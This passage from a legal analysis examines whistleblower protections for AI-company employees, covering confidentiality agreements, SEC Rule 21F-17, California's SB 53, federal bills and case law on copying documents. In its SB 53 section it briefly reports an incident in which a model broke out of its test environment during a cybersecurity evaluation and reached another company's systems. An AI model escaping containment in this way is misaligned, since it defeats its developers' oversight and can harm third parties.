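A company could grant the first three requests without giving up any secrets. The fourth is much harder to accept, because the company would have to tolerate the publication of confidential material, and the employee would presumably judge whether the other processes had failed. The signers answered that a company could avoid this by building a process that works. This answer is fair where the employee and the company disagree about how serious a risk is, but it does not help a company whose process worked and whose employee disliked the result.

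### The complaint to the SEC

Some OpenAI insiders also tried to use existing law. On 1 July 2024 a lawyer for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then SEC chair, about a formal complaint against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a source in Congress and published it that month.

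The lawyer, Stephen Kohn, alleged four violations, which his firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, lists in *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities. They had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though the agreements broke securities rules. And they had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers. Those payments can be large. By mid-2025, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, according to Bullock and Arnold.

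Kohn asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement, to make the company tell past and current employees about their right to report, and to fine it for all the improper agreements.

### What SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. Under the rule, published in the eCFR as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, no person may "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. This includes enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to enforce one, except for certain agreements about information from a lawyer's representation of a client.

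The SEC's first case under the rule involving a confidentiality agreement was against the engineering company KBR, which it fined $130,000. KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it could fire them if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its legal department's approval. The SEC (2015) didn't know of anyone the warning had stopped from reporting, but charged KBR because the warning could have that effect.

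The case against D. E. Shaw is closer to the facts at OpenAI. Between 2011 and 2023, the firm required about 400 departing employees to declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. If they did not sign, they could lose deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars. The SEC found that the firm's agreements had at first discouraged one former employee from contacting SEC staff, and D. E. Shaw paid $10 million.

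Foot Locker, a shoe retailer, had departing employees sign agreements that expressly allowed them to take part in government investigations but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC found in *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc.* (2026) that this waiver also broke the rule because it removed an incentive to report. Foot Locker paid $148,000 over about 148 agreements.

These penalties are small for a large AI company. Before D. E. Shaw, the SEC had never imposed more than $400,000 for breaches of this rule alone, according to NYU's *$10 Million Penalty Against D.E. Shaw a Major Step*. The security company Brink's paid that amount for using illegal clauses with at least 10,000 employees, or about $40 per employee. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) notes that Foot Locker's penalty, about $1,000 per contract, was far below many earlier ones.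 A fine of that size would hardly matter to an AI company that wanted to silence an engineer with $2 million in equity, though the company might care more about the publicity.

The rule applies to private as well as public companies, so it covers AI developers that have never sold shares to the public. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, paid $225,000 over a waiver of awards like Foot Locker's, and Jason Burt, regional director of the SEC's Denver office, warned that "both private and public companies" must comply (SEC, 2023). Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, questions whether the SEC's power is as broad as the words "no person". KBR, D. E. Shaw, Monolith and Foot Locker all settled, so no judge tested the SEC's reading in those cases. But the doubt matters less for AI developers than for private individuals, because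 developers sell stakes to investors and so already have to obey securities law.

A more serious limit is that Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with SEC staff about possible securities violations. An engineer could use it to report that her company had told investors a model passed a safety test it had failed, or had hidden a theft of model weights from investors while raising money. It would not cover a report to the SEC that the company had released a dangerous model after honestly disclosing the danger. Nor does it cover a report to a biosecurity official on any subject.

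### What came of the complaint

The SEC does not appear to have charged OpenAI. According to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), the Foot Locker order of May 2026 was the first action under Rule 21F-17 since Paul Atkins became chair in April 2025, so the SEC brought no such case against OpenAI in his first year. It is not known whether the SEC investigated OpenAI, because it does not normally announce when it closes an inquiry without charges.

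Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman on 1 August 2024 to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions, how many requests employees had made to disclose information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023 (Grassley, 2024). He set a deadline of 15 August, but no reply seems to have become public.

The lack of a charge against OpenAI is weak evidence that its agreements were lawful. If Kohn described them accurately, two of his four allegations closely match conduct the SEC has penalised. KBR also required prior approval, and Monolith and Foot Locker also made people waive awards. OpenAI's quick reversal would not necessarily have protected it, since Foot Locker started to remove its clause before SEC staff contacted it and still had to pay.

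### When courts refuse to enforce the contract

For reports to other agencies, an employee may have to rely on a doctrine, developed by judges, that lets US courts refuse to enforce an agreement if enforcement would harm an important public policy. Courts normally enforce what competent adults agree to. In a whistleblower case, a judge typically weighs the employer's interest in confidentiality against the public's interest in the disclosure.

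The doctrine works best for a limited report of lawbreaking to an agency that can act on it. Suppose an engineer tells California's attorney general that her company lied to customers about a failed safety test. The state has an obvious interest in enforcing its laws, and the company has little legitimate interest in hiding fraud from it, so she would very probably win. Her case would be weaker if she also handed over unrelated files or told a newspaper.

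A court's decision is much harder to predict if an employee reported a lawful but dangerous release, because both sides would have reasonable arguments. She could argue that public safety is itself an important policy, and cite SB 53 as evidence that California wants officials to hear about catastrophic risks. The company could respond that the legislature decided in SB 53 which employees to protect and which dangers to cover, and that a judge should not extend that list by rewriting a private contract.

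The outcome also depends on where the case is heard and which state's law applies, because the doctrine varies between states. A contract may specify the law of a state where the employee has never worked. If it sends disputes to a private arbitrator, the result may never become public, in which case it can't guide other employees. Even a favourable ruling can leave the question unresolved, as the one in *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* did. The Institute for Law & AI says employees often cannot predict whether court-made whistleblower protections in general will apply, even with a lawyer's help.

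### Voiding a clause or forbidding it

A legislature can reduce this uncertainty by voiding a clause when an employer tries to use it against a whistleblower. Congress did this in 18 U.S.C. § 1514A, which covers reports of fraud at listed companies and bars agreements from waiving the rights it creates. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill, would do the same for its protections.

This gives an employee a good defence if her employer sues, but it gives the employer little reason to remove the clause. At worst, a court will ignore the clause, and until then it deters anyone who does not know the law or cannot afford to rely on it.

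Legislatures and agencies can instead forbid employers to use the clause, as the SEC did with Rule 21F-17. The employer then breaks the law as soon as it puts the clause in a contract, so the agency does not have to wait for a lawsuit against a whistleblower. This is a large advantage because people who decided not to report are very hard to find. The SEC could not identify anyone whom KBR's or Foot Locker's wording had silenced, but it still made both companies pay.

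A ban also has drawbacks. It can penalise a company that simply forgot to update an old template, which was part of Foot Locker's problem, and it does little if the agency rarely enforces it. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that voiding clauses may be less controversial. But the two approaches work well together, since a ban removes clauses that deter employees from reporting, and voiding protects employees if the company ignores the ban. California's Government Code § 12964.5 already does both for exit agreements. It forbids clauses that stop departing employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace and makes them unenforceable. SB 53 also forbids contracts that block certain reports about catastrophic risk, but only for the employees it covers.

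### Wording that protects secrets and permits reports

AI companies have good reasons to use confidentiality agreements. Requiring everyone with access to a secret to sign one is among the most common ways to meet the "reasonable measures" condition of trade secret law. The agreements also protect material that may not be a trade secret, such as customers' personal data or the details of an unfixed security flaw. Employees in this industry often move to competitors, and they can learn from the agreement what they must keep confidential when they do.

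Non-disparagement clauses are harder to justify than confidentiality clauses, because they give secrets no protection that a confidentiality clause doesn't already provide. They make some sense in a settlement, where both sides want the dispute to end, but much less as a condition for keeping pay that someone has already earned.

None of the reasons for confidentiality requires a company to block reports to the government. After the SEC's case, KBR added a statement, reproduced by the law firm Seyfarth, that employees could report possible violations of federal law to any government agency or to Congress without getting the legal department's approval or telling the company. D. E. Shaw's 2019 agreement was clearer about secrets because it expressly let employees give regulators confidential information, "including documents". But it excluded material "protected from disclosure by any applicable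 law or privilege". That phrase was probably meant to cover material such as lawyers' advice, but a nervous engineer could read it as excluding trade secrets.

Both texts also focus on violations of law, so they would not clearly cover a warning about a lawful but dangerous model. An AI company could fix these problems with a clause such as this:

> Nothing in this agreement prevents you from reporting a suspected violation of law, or a serious danger to public health or safety, to a government agency, or from consulting a lawyer about it. Your report may include trade secrets and other confidential information if you send it in confidence. You do not need the company's permission, you do not have to tell the company, and you may keep any award.

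The company could add that employees should not send model weights unless the agency asks for them and provides a secure way to receive them. This would protect its most valuable secret and would barely affect most reports, though the SEC might object if the limit kept relevant evidence from its staff.

The wording has to appear in every agreement that restricts disclosure, including the exit papers. In 2017 D. E. Shaw emailed all its employees to say that none of its agreements stopped them from going to regulators, and it put similar language in its internal policies. The SEC still fined the firm, which did not change its employment contracts until 2019 or its exit release until 2023.

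## Do AI whistleblower laws cover reports that contain trade secrets?

California's main whistleblower law does not cover disclosures of trade secrets, so an employer may be able to fire someone for giving one to a regulator. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, protects certain employees from retaliation and has no such exclusion. A bill in Congress would protect many more people, but it has not passed. None of these measures clearly prevents a company from suing an employee over a trade secret in her report.

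### The exemption in California's general law

California Labor Code § 1102.5 applies to employees in every industry. It prohibits employers from punishing employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of a statute or regulation. Employees can report to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Employers also may not adopt policies that prevent such reports. An employer that retaliates can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000, in addition to other remedies.

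But subdivision (g), in FindLaw's text, excludes from the section employers' policies on the confidentiality of "trade secret information" and "actions by employers against employees who violate" that confidentiality. It makes the same exclusions for lawyer-client and physician-patient privilege.

The effect of the exemption depends on what counts as violating confidentiality. A company would argue that any disclosure to an outsider without its permission does. It could point out that an employee who gives a regulator a memo from the company's lawyers breaches a confidence even if the regulator keeps the memo secret, and that the same rule should apply to trade secrets because the legislature put them in the same sentence. On this reading, the company could dismiss an engineer for attaching a description of its training method to a report of fraud.

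The engineer would answer that she violated nothing, because a secret the attorney general holds in confidence is still a secret. She could add that the federal immunity in section 1833(b) protects her from liability for this disclosure under any trade secret law, including California's. It would be odd if the same disclosure still violated trade secret confidentiality. But the immunity does not settle that question, because it limits liability under trade secret law and § 1102.5 is employment law.

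The engineer's reading makes more sense. Under the company's reading, § 1102.5 would protect little, because so much technical evidence at an AI company is arguably a trade secret. But the wording fits either reading, and an engineer who relies on the wrong one could lose her job.

Even under the company's interpretation, the exemption does not cover facts that are just confidential or embarrassing. An engineer who reports a lie about a failed safety test but leaves out the technical details is therefore probably still protected.

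The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies two other gaps in § 1102.5. The statute does not protect contractors, although AI companies often use them to attack and evaluate models. It also covers only reports of lawbreaking, so it does not protect an employee who reports a dangerous but legal release, whether or not her report contains a trade secret.

### Whom SB 53 protects, and for which reports

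Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which SB 53 added, protects some reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to LawAI, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026. Other companies have very probably passed that threshold since.

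The section protects only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property, and a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. LawAI points out that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, since they try to prevent such thefts. A court could also limit it to the few people who work on catastrophic risks. An employee whose status is unclear may not learn whether the law protects her until after the company has punished her.

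A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk. She can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. A catastrophic risk must meet all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
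- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 can protect an employee's job in a case that the federal immunity does not cover. In the earlier example, an engineer finds that her company's new model gives novices reliable help with growing a dangerous virus, and her managers lawfully release it anyway. She is almost certainly a covered employee because she tests models for this kind of risk. An outbreak could easily injure more than 50 people, and the official she wants to warn works for a federal authority. If she has reasonable cause to believe that the danger is this serious, the company may not dismiss her for reporting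 it.

The section does not cover many other serious dangers, such as a risk to 30 people or a risk of hundreds of deaths across separate incidents. It also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, however large the damage.

SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk can be hard to apply. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a real incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An engineer who had foreseen the escape could have reported it as a catastrophic risk only if she had reasonable cause to expect damage on the scale the law requires. Her evidence would probably have included the design of the evaluation, which her employer could call a trade secret.

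SB 53's list of recipients is also shorter than § 1102.5's. A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She cannot warn the state's Office of Emergency Services about a danger that breaks no law, even though developers must send that office incident reports. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the phrase may not include members of Congress.

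An employee who sues for retaliation has to show only that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for "legitimate, independent reasons". Meanwhile, a judge can order temporary relief, such as keeping her in her job, and an appeal does not suspend that order. LawAI calls the $10,000 penalty meagre compared with the $1 million maximum for other violations of SB 53, but notes that an employee's lawsuit for damages might deter a company more.

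### What SB 53 leaves out about trade secrets

Section 1107.1, as FindLaw reproduces it, contains no trade secret exemption. Subdivision (a) forbids a developer from punishing a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, or using a contract that prevents such a report. On its face, this protects a report equally whether or not a training document is attached.

The better argument is that the trade secret exemption in § 1102.5(g) does not apply to an employee's report under § 1107.1. Subdivision (g) begins with the words "This section", so it limits only § 1102.5. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, so its drafters had thought about trade secrets. A company could respond that § 1107.1 leaves § 1102.5 intact, that the two sections belong to one scheme, and that the legislature did not mean to remove the exemption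 for companies whose secrets are among the most valuable in the state. No court appears to have ruled on the question, and § 1107.1 took effect only in January 2026.

Subdivision (b) of § 1107.1 is less helpful to employees because it bars only contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a disclosure "protected under Section 1102.5". If § 1102.5 does not protect the disclosure of trade secrets, subdivision (b) does not stop a contract from forbidding it. For example, if a covered employee wants to report that her company cheated a customer over a bill, and her proof includes secret details of its computing system, a confidentiality agreement might validly forbid her to disclose those details. If her report concerned a catastrophic danger, subdivision (a) would apply instead, and its ban on contracts does not have this gap.

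The two sections can also treat colleagues differently. Suppose a safety researcher and a chip engineer both learn that their company has broken its published safety framework, and both send the same secret document to the attorney general. The researcher is a covered employee, so she can rely on § 1107.1. The engineer probably is not, and would then have to rely on § 1102.5, which protects reports about SB 53 by any employee but contains the trade secret exemption. The company might therefore be able to dismiss the engineer for the report, but not the researcher.

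### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in Congress, would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, including Chuck Grassley, introduced it on 15 May 2025, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. The Senate committee responsible for the bill had not acted on it by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

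The federal bill would protect reports of any violation of federal law connected with AI. It would also protect reports of dangers that break no law, provided the danger is "substantial and specific", it threatens national security or public health or safety, and the company has failed to deal with it properly. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labour law blog OnLabor, gives the example of chatbots that form emotional bonds with users and contribute to psychotic episodes. That would probably not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it would be a danger to public health under the federal bill.

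The bill also covers reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. Reporting such a weakness helps protect the company's secrets, even if the company would prefer that nobody outside knew about it. Bullock and Arnold read this provision as covering both model weights and algorithmic secrets. The case for weights is easier because the bill defines the technology as an "artificial system" with a certain level of performance, which describes a model, or perhaps training software, better than it describes a method written on a whiteboard.

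An employee could report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the US attorney general, or any member or committee of Congress. She could also report to a supervisor, or to a colleague she reasonably believes can deal with the problem. If the company retaliated, she would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, she could usually take the case to a federal jury. The remedies would include reinstatement, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that covers her legal fees.

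The bill does not mention trade secrets. Bullock and Arnold think its list of permitted recipients protects them, because the list excludes the media and watchdog groups as well as competitors. Limiting the recipients is a reasonable way to keep a secret from spreading, but it does not protect an employee whose company sues her over a report to a permitted recipient.

Its non-waiver clause helps her somewhat more. No contract could waive or alter the rights in the bill, including by requiring arbitration first. Bullock and Arnold conclude that this "clearly resolves the NDA issue". It would stop a company from using a confidentiality agreement to defend a dismissal. It is less clear whether it would also defeat a lawsuit for breach of that agreement, because the clause preserves a right against retaliation, and the bill does not separately give employees a right to disclose.

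### Whether a ban on retaliation stops a lawsuit

Suppose the engineer sends her virus findings to the federal official with the full test report attached. SB 53 prohibits the company from firing her for this, so it sues her for trade secret misappropriation instead.

An employee sued for giving an official a report that contains trade secrets would argue that the lawsuit is retaliation. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate and does not limit retaliation to employment decisions. Defending the lawsuit could cost her more than losing her job, and a company could easily get around the ban if it were free to sue instead. The rules on proof also help her. If the company's only complaint is that she gave the report to the official, it has no independent reason to sue, because the statute protects that disclosure. It would have an independent reason if she had also sent the report to a friend at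 a competitor.

The company would reply that the First Amendment protects its right to go to court. In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a federal labour agency could not halt an employer's well-founded lawsuit against employees, even if the employer had filed it to retaliate. The case concerned a different statute, but a judge might apply the same reasoning to a whistleblower law.

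The company can also sue the engineer in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, even if it has to keep employing her, because a state law such as SB 53 cannot abolish a claim that Congress created. SB 53 might let her countersue for the harm the lawsuit caused her, but she would still have to defend herself against the company's claim. She could not rely on the federal immunity, because she does not suspect a violation of law.

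The federal bill would not clearly improve her position. It bans discrimination "in the terms and conditions of employment or post-employment", and the company would argue that suing her for damages does not change the terms of either. The word "post-employment" suggests that the bill covers some acts against former staff, but a court would have to decide whether a lawsuit is one of them.

The bill might not even protect her job. It covers "any lawful act" of providing information, so the company could argue that disclosing its secret was unlawful. If she were reporting a suspected crime in confidence, she could answer that section 1833(b) gives her immunity for the disclosure. She would not have that defense if she reported a danger that breaks no law. Protection for reporting such dangers is the bill's most valuable addition to existing law, but it is weakest when the report contains a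 trade secret.

She could respond that "lawful" means only that she committed no crime, and that she lacks the intent required for criminal trade secret theft. Congress used the same phrase in 18 U.S.C. § 1514A, the law on fraud at listed companies, so judges would probably consult decisions under that statute. Congress could avoid the argument by extending section 1833(b) to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger. Companies would risk little more than they do now, because employees could still disclose the secret only to the same officials and in confidence.

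### What critics want Congress to change

The analysis *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) supports the federal bill and recommends a long list of amendments to it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a think tank, produced it in July 2026.

Their main objection is to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response to it, and that the company could defend almost any response as adequate. They want Congress to delete the phrase and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger. This somewhat overstates the burden. The bill protects a reasonable belief, so the employee would not have to prove that the response failed. But the phrase could also lead employees to disclose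 more trade secrets. To show that her belief was reasonable, an employee may have to describe the company's safeguards and explain why they do not work, which takes more technical detail than describing the danger alone.

They also object that the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law. A researcher who reported that her company had broken SB 53 would have no federal protection unless her report also described a substantial danger or a federal violation. The gap is large because states have passed most AI safety laws.

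The bill also leaves out many professional model testers. A researcher at an independent evaluation organisation may work on an unreleased model under an agreement between that organisation and the developer. She is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor, so the bill would not protect her if the developer pressed her employer to remove her. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The federal trade secret immunity already covers such a researcher, but only when she reports a suspected violation of law.

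They want to add a ban on agreements that deter reports, modelled on SEC Rule 21F-17, because the non-waiver clause alone would not stop companies from using them. They would also count equity when calculating lost pay and allow fines of up to 1 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which is up to $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

With these changes, the bill would protect employees much better against dismissal and contracts used to threaten them. None of the changes would give employees immunity from claims of trade secret misappropriation.

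### Other proposals in Congress

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress passes a defence bill every year. They say the amendment adds contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covers them. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so the amendment is not law.

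*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft from June, has a whistleblower section based on the same model. It covers the same people and recipients and offers the same remedies, but it defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law and drops the separate category for security weaknesses. It includes dangers only by reference to the disclosures that federal employees may make under 5 U.S.C. § 2302(b), which include disclosures of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

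This borrowing could create a new problem for reports that contain trade secrets. The federal employees' statute generally excludes disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law", and a company could argue that trade secret law prohibits disclosing trade secrets. The draft also covers only a "lawful disclosure", so it has the same weakness as Grassley's bill.

The draft would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could override several state laws on AI developers. Laws of general application would survive, so California's § 1102.5 would remain in force with its trade secret exemption, while § 1107.1, which has no such exemption, might not. A company would argue that § 1107.1 regulates AI development, and an employee would argue that it regulates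 employment.

The sponsors have since turned part of that work into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on safety reporting and audits. Representative Jay Obernolte announced it on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and the House sent it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would let members of the public, presumably including employees, report critical safety incidents confidentially to the Department of Commerce.

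The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting obligations on developers. Those obligations cover what developers themselves disclose or have others check, so SB 53's protection for employees who report dangers would probably remain in force. But if the federal law overrode some of SB 53's duties for developers, employees would have fewer violations of state law to report.

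A separate House bill would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any workplace under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). She and two colleagues introduced it on 9 October 2026. The commission has authority over most private companies, including AI developers.

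### New York's broader standard

New York's general whistleblower statute, Labor Law § 740, already protects private-sector employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough, whereas SB 53 requires more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The New York statute also covers former employees and some contractors.

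The statute normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before she goes to a public body, though there are exceptions, including for an imminent and serious danger. This gives the employer a chance to fix the problem before she discloses the secret outside the company, but also time to prepare a lawsuit.

The statute helps only people whose employment New York law governs. If a model endangers 20 people but violates no law, a researcher in a company's New York office could report it and be protected, while a colleague in San Francisco who reported it would have no protection under California's statutes. The company could still bring a federal trade secret claim against either researcher.

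| Law and status in December 2026 | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act, § 1833(b) (in force) | Any individual | Suspected violations of law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence | Immunity from trade secret claims, but no job protection |
| California Labor Code § 1102.5 (in force) | Employees in any industry | Violations of law | Government agencies, superiors, colleagues who can investigate | Exempts employers' secrecy policies and action against employees who violate trade secret confidentiality |
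| SB 53, Labor Code § 1107.1 (in force) | Employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues who can investigate | No exemption in the text, apparently untested in court |
| New York Labor Law § 740 (in force) | Current and former employees, some contractors | Violations of law and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Cannot block a federal trade secret claim |
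| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, poor responses to serious dangers, security weaknesses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues who can act | Not mentioned, but protects only "lawful" acts |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, and dangers that federal employees may report | Same as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not mentioned, but protects only "lawful" acts |

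## How much company material may an employee copy?

US law sets no fixed limit on how much an employee may copy to support a report, so courts decide afterwards whether she copied too much. She has a good chance of defending herself if she copied a few documents that bear directly on the wrongdoing and gave them only to a regulator or her lawyer, but a poor chance if she copied in bulk. Even if she is immune from a trade secret claim, she may face claims under contract, computer access and copyright law.

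### Telling and taking

The law often gives employees more protection for telling an official that a model failed a safety test than for copying the test report. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI Federal Bank in San Diego, reported suspected wrongdoing to the SEC and to the bank's main regulator. He also emailed bank files to his personal account, printed audit reports and loaded files onto a USB drive. In *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc.* (2017), Judge Cynthia Bashant of the Southern District of California ruled that the bank could not enforce its confidentiality agreement against him for what he told the regulators. She left a jury to decide whether the bank could enforce the agreement over the files he took.

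SB 53 protects a covered employee for disclosing information but does not mention copying documents. A developer could therefore draw the same distinction, conceding that it may not dismiss her for the report but saying that it dismissed her for the copying.

Employees copy documents mainly because officials are more likely to act on a tip supported by documents. Bashant quoted legal scholars who noted that the SEC received over 3,200 tips in the 2013 fiscal year, and that documents help its staff identify the serious ones. Employees also fear that the evidence will disappear. Erhart said that the bank had told its auditors not to record suspected violations in writing, and that he had heard it was breaking into the locked cabinets at his desk. A dismissed employee usually loses access to the company's systems the same day, so she cannot copy anything afterwards.

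Suing over the copying is attractive to an employer because its computer logs may easily prove the copying, and it can sue without addressing whether the employee's allegations were true. BofI sued Erhart within days of his own lawsuit, bringing eight claims that included breach of contract, fraud and conversion. *Another Court Provides Strong Support for Whistleblower Use of Confidential Employer Documents* (2017), by Berger Montague, a law firm that supports whistleblowers, calls such claims a "powerful silencing device".

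### Bulk copying and selective copying

Mary Cafasso worked for the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems. When she learned that the company was about to end her job, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages, to prepare a suit under the False Claims Act. She read the file names but opened none of the documents. According to the National Law Review's *In Ninth Circuit, Whistleblowers Not Exempt From Confidentiality Agreements* (2011), the documents included trade secrets of General Dynamics and other contractors, messages with lawyers, and a patent application under a government secrecy order.

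In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2009), the District of Arizona ruled for General Dynamics on its breach of contract claim against Cafasso, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the result in 2011. The appeals court saw "some merit" in an exception for whistleblowers but did not adopt one. It said an employee seeking one would have to show why removing the documents was "reasonably necessary" to pursue her claim. Cafasso could not have shown this, because she did not know what most of the documents said.

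Bashant adopted the test the Ninth Circuit had only suggested, and put the burden of meeting it on the employee. Erhart swore that each document related to a specific allegation and that he had opened it properly in the course of his audits. Bashant had seen lists of the files and thought many appeared to relate to his allegations, so she let him take his defence to trial. In 2022 the jury rejected all six of the bank's remaining counterclaims and awarded him $1.5 million, according to the press release *Whistleblower Wins Jury Verdict Against BofI Federal Bank* (2022). The Ninth Circuit upheld the award (Bloomberg Law, *BofI Fails to Overturn $1.5 Million to Whistleblowing Auditor*, 2025). In July 2025 the bank asked the Supreme Court to undo it (Konnath, *Axos Wants Justices To Undo Auditor's $1.5M Retaliation Win*, 2025).

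Erhart's victory is encouraging for employees but a weak precedent. The Ninth Circuit's opinion is unpublished, and the order that set out the test for copying came from a trial judge whose rulings don't bind other courts. He also waited almost ten years from his first complaint to the appeal ruling.

### When an employer may dismiss someone for copying

Cafasso and Erhart were defending against claims for damages. Other employees have sued over their dismissal, and an employee can lose such a suit without owing the company anything.

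Kathleen Niswander, a claims adjuster who worked from home for Cincinnati Insurance, joined a class action over unequal pay for women. When her lawyers asked for documents, she found nothing about pay. She sent them other papers instead, including policyholders' claim files, which she thought would jog her memory of how her supervisor had retaliated against her. The company dismissed her. The Sixth Circuit's *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008) upheld the dismissal after weighing six factors:

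- how the employee obtained the documents
- who received them
- how confidential they were, and how relevant to her claim
- why she produced them, for example in answer to a formal request in a lawsuit
- how much the employer's privacy policy covered
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

Niswander lost her case even though she had the files at home for her work and gave them only to her lawyers. The claim files did not prove anything by themselves, and she could have written notes of the incidents instead. The company also sued her for conversion, but it lost that claim in the trial court and did not appeal.

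The Sixth Circuit drew on two earlier cases that show how much it can matter where an employee got the documents and who received them. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas* (1996), an employee searched his supervisor's desk in the evening, copied a list that ranked staff for layoffs, and showed it to a colleague who was due to lose his job. The Ninth Circuit held that the law did not protect this. In *Kempcke v. Monsanto* (1998), a manager found documents on a computer the company had issued him that seemed to reveal a plan to push out older managers. He gave them to his lawyer and refused to return them, and the Eighth Circuit let his retaliation claim go ahead.

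The New Jersey Supreme Court was more generous to the employee in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010). Joyce Quinlan, a human resources officer suing her employer for sex discrimination, had copied more than 1,800 pages and given them to her lawyer. Littler (2010), a law firm that represents employers, says many of the pages contained colleagues' social security numbers and salaries. She later copied her boss's performance appraisal, and her lawyers used it while questioning a witness. The company dismissed her for "theft of company property", according to Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers with Little Protection*. The court held that the law protected her lawyers' use of the appraisal but not her copying, and it reinstated the jury's verdict in her favour, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim*.

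That distinction is hard to apply, since the lawyers could use the appraisal only because Quinlan had copied it. An employer that reacts to the copying before anyone uses the documents would be in a stronger position than Curtiss-Wright was. New Jersey employees also run some risk of prosecution. In *State v. Saavedra* (2015), the same court refused to dismiss criminal charges against a school board employee who had taken 367 documents for her discrimination suit, although she could still argue at trial that she was justified. Her case involved public records, so it is only weak evidence of the risk to employees of private companies.

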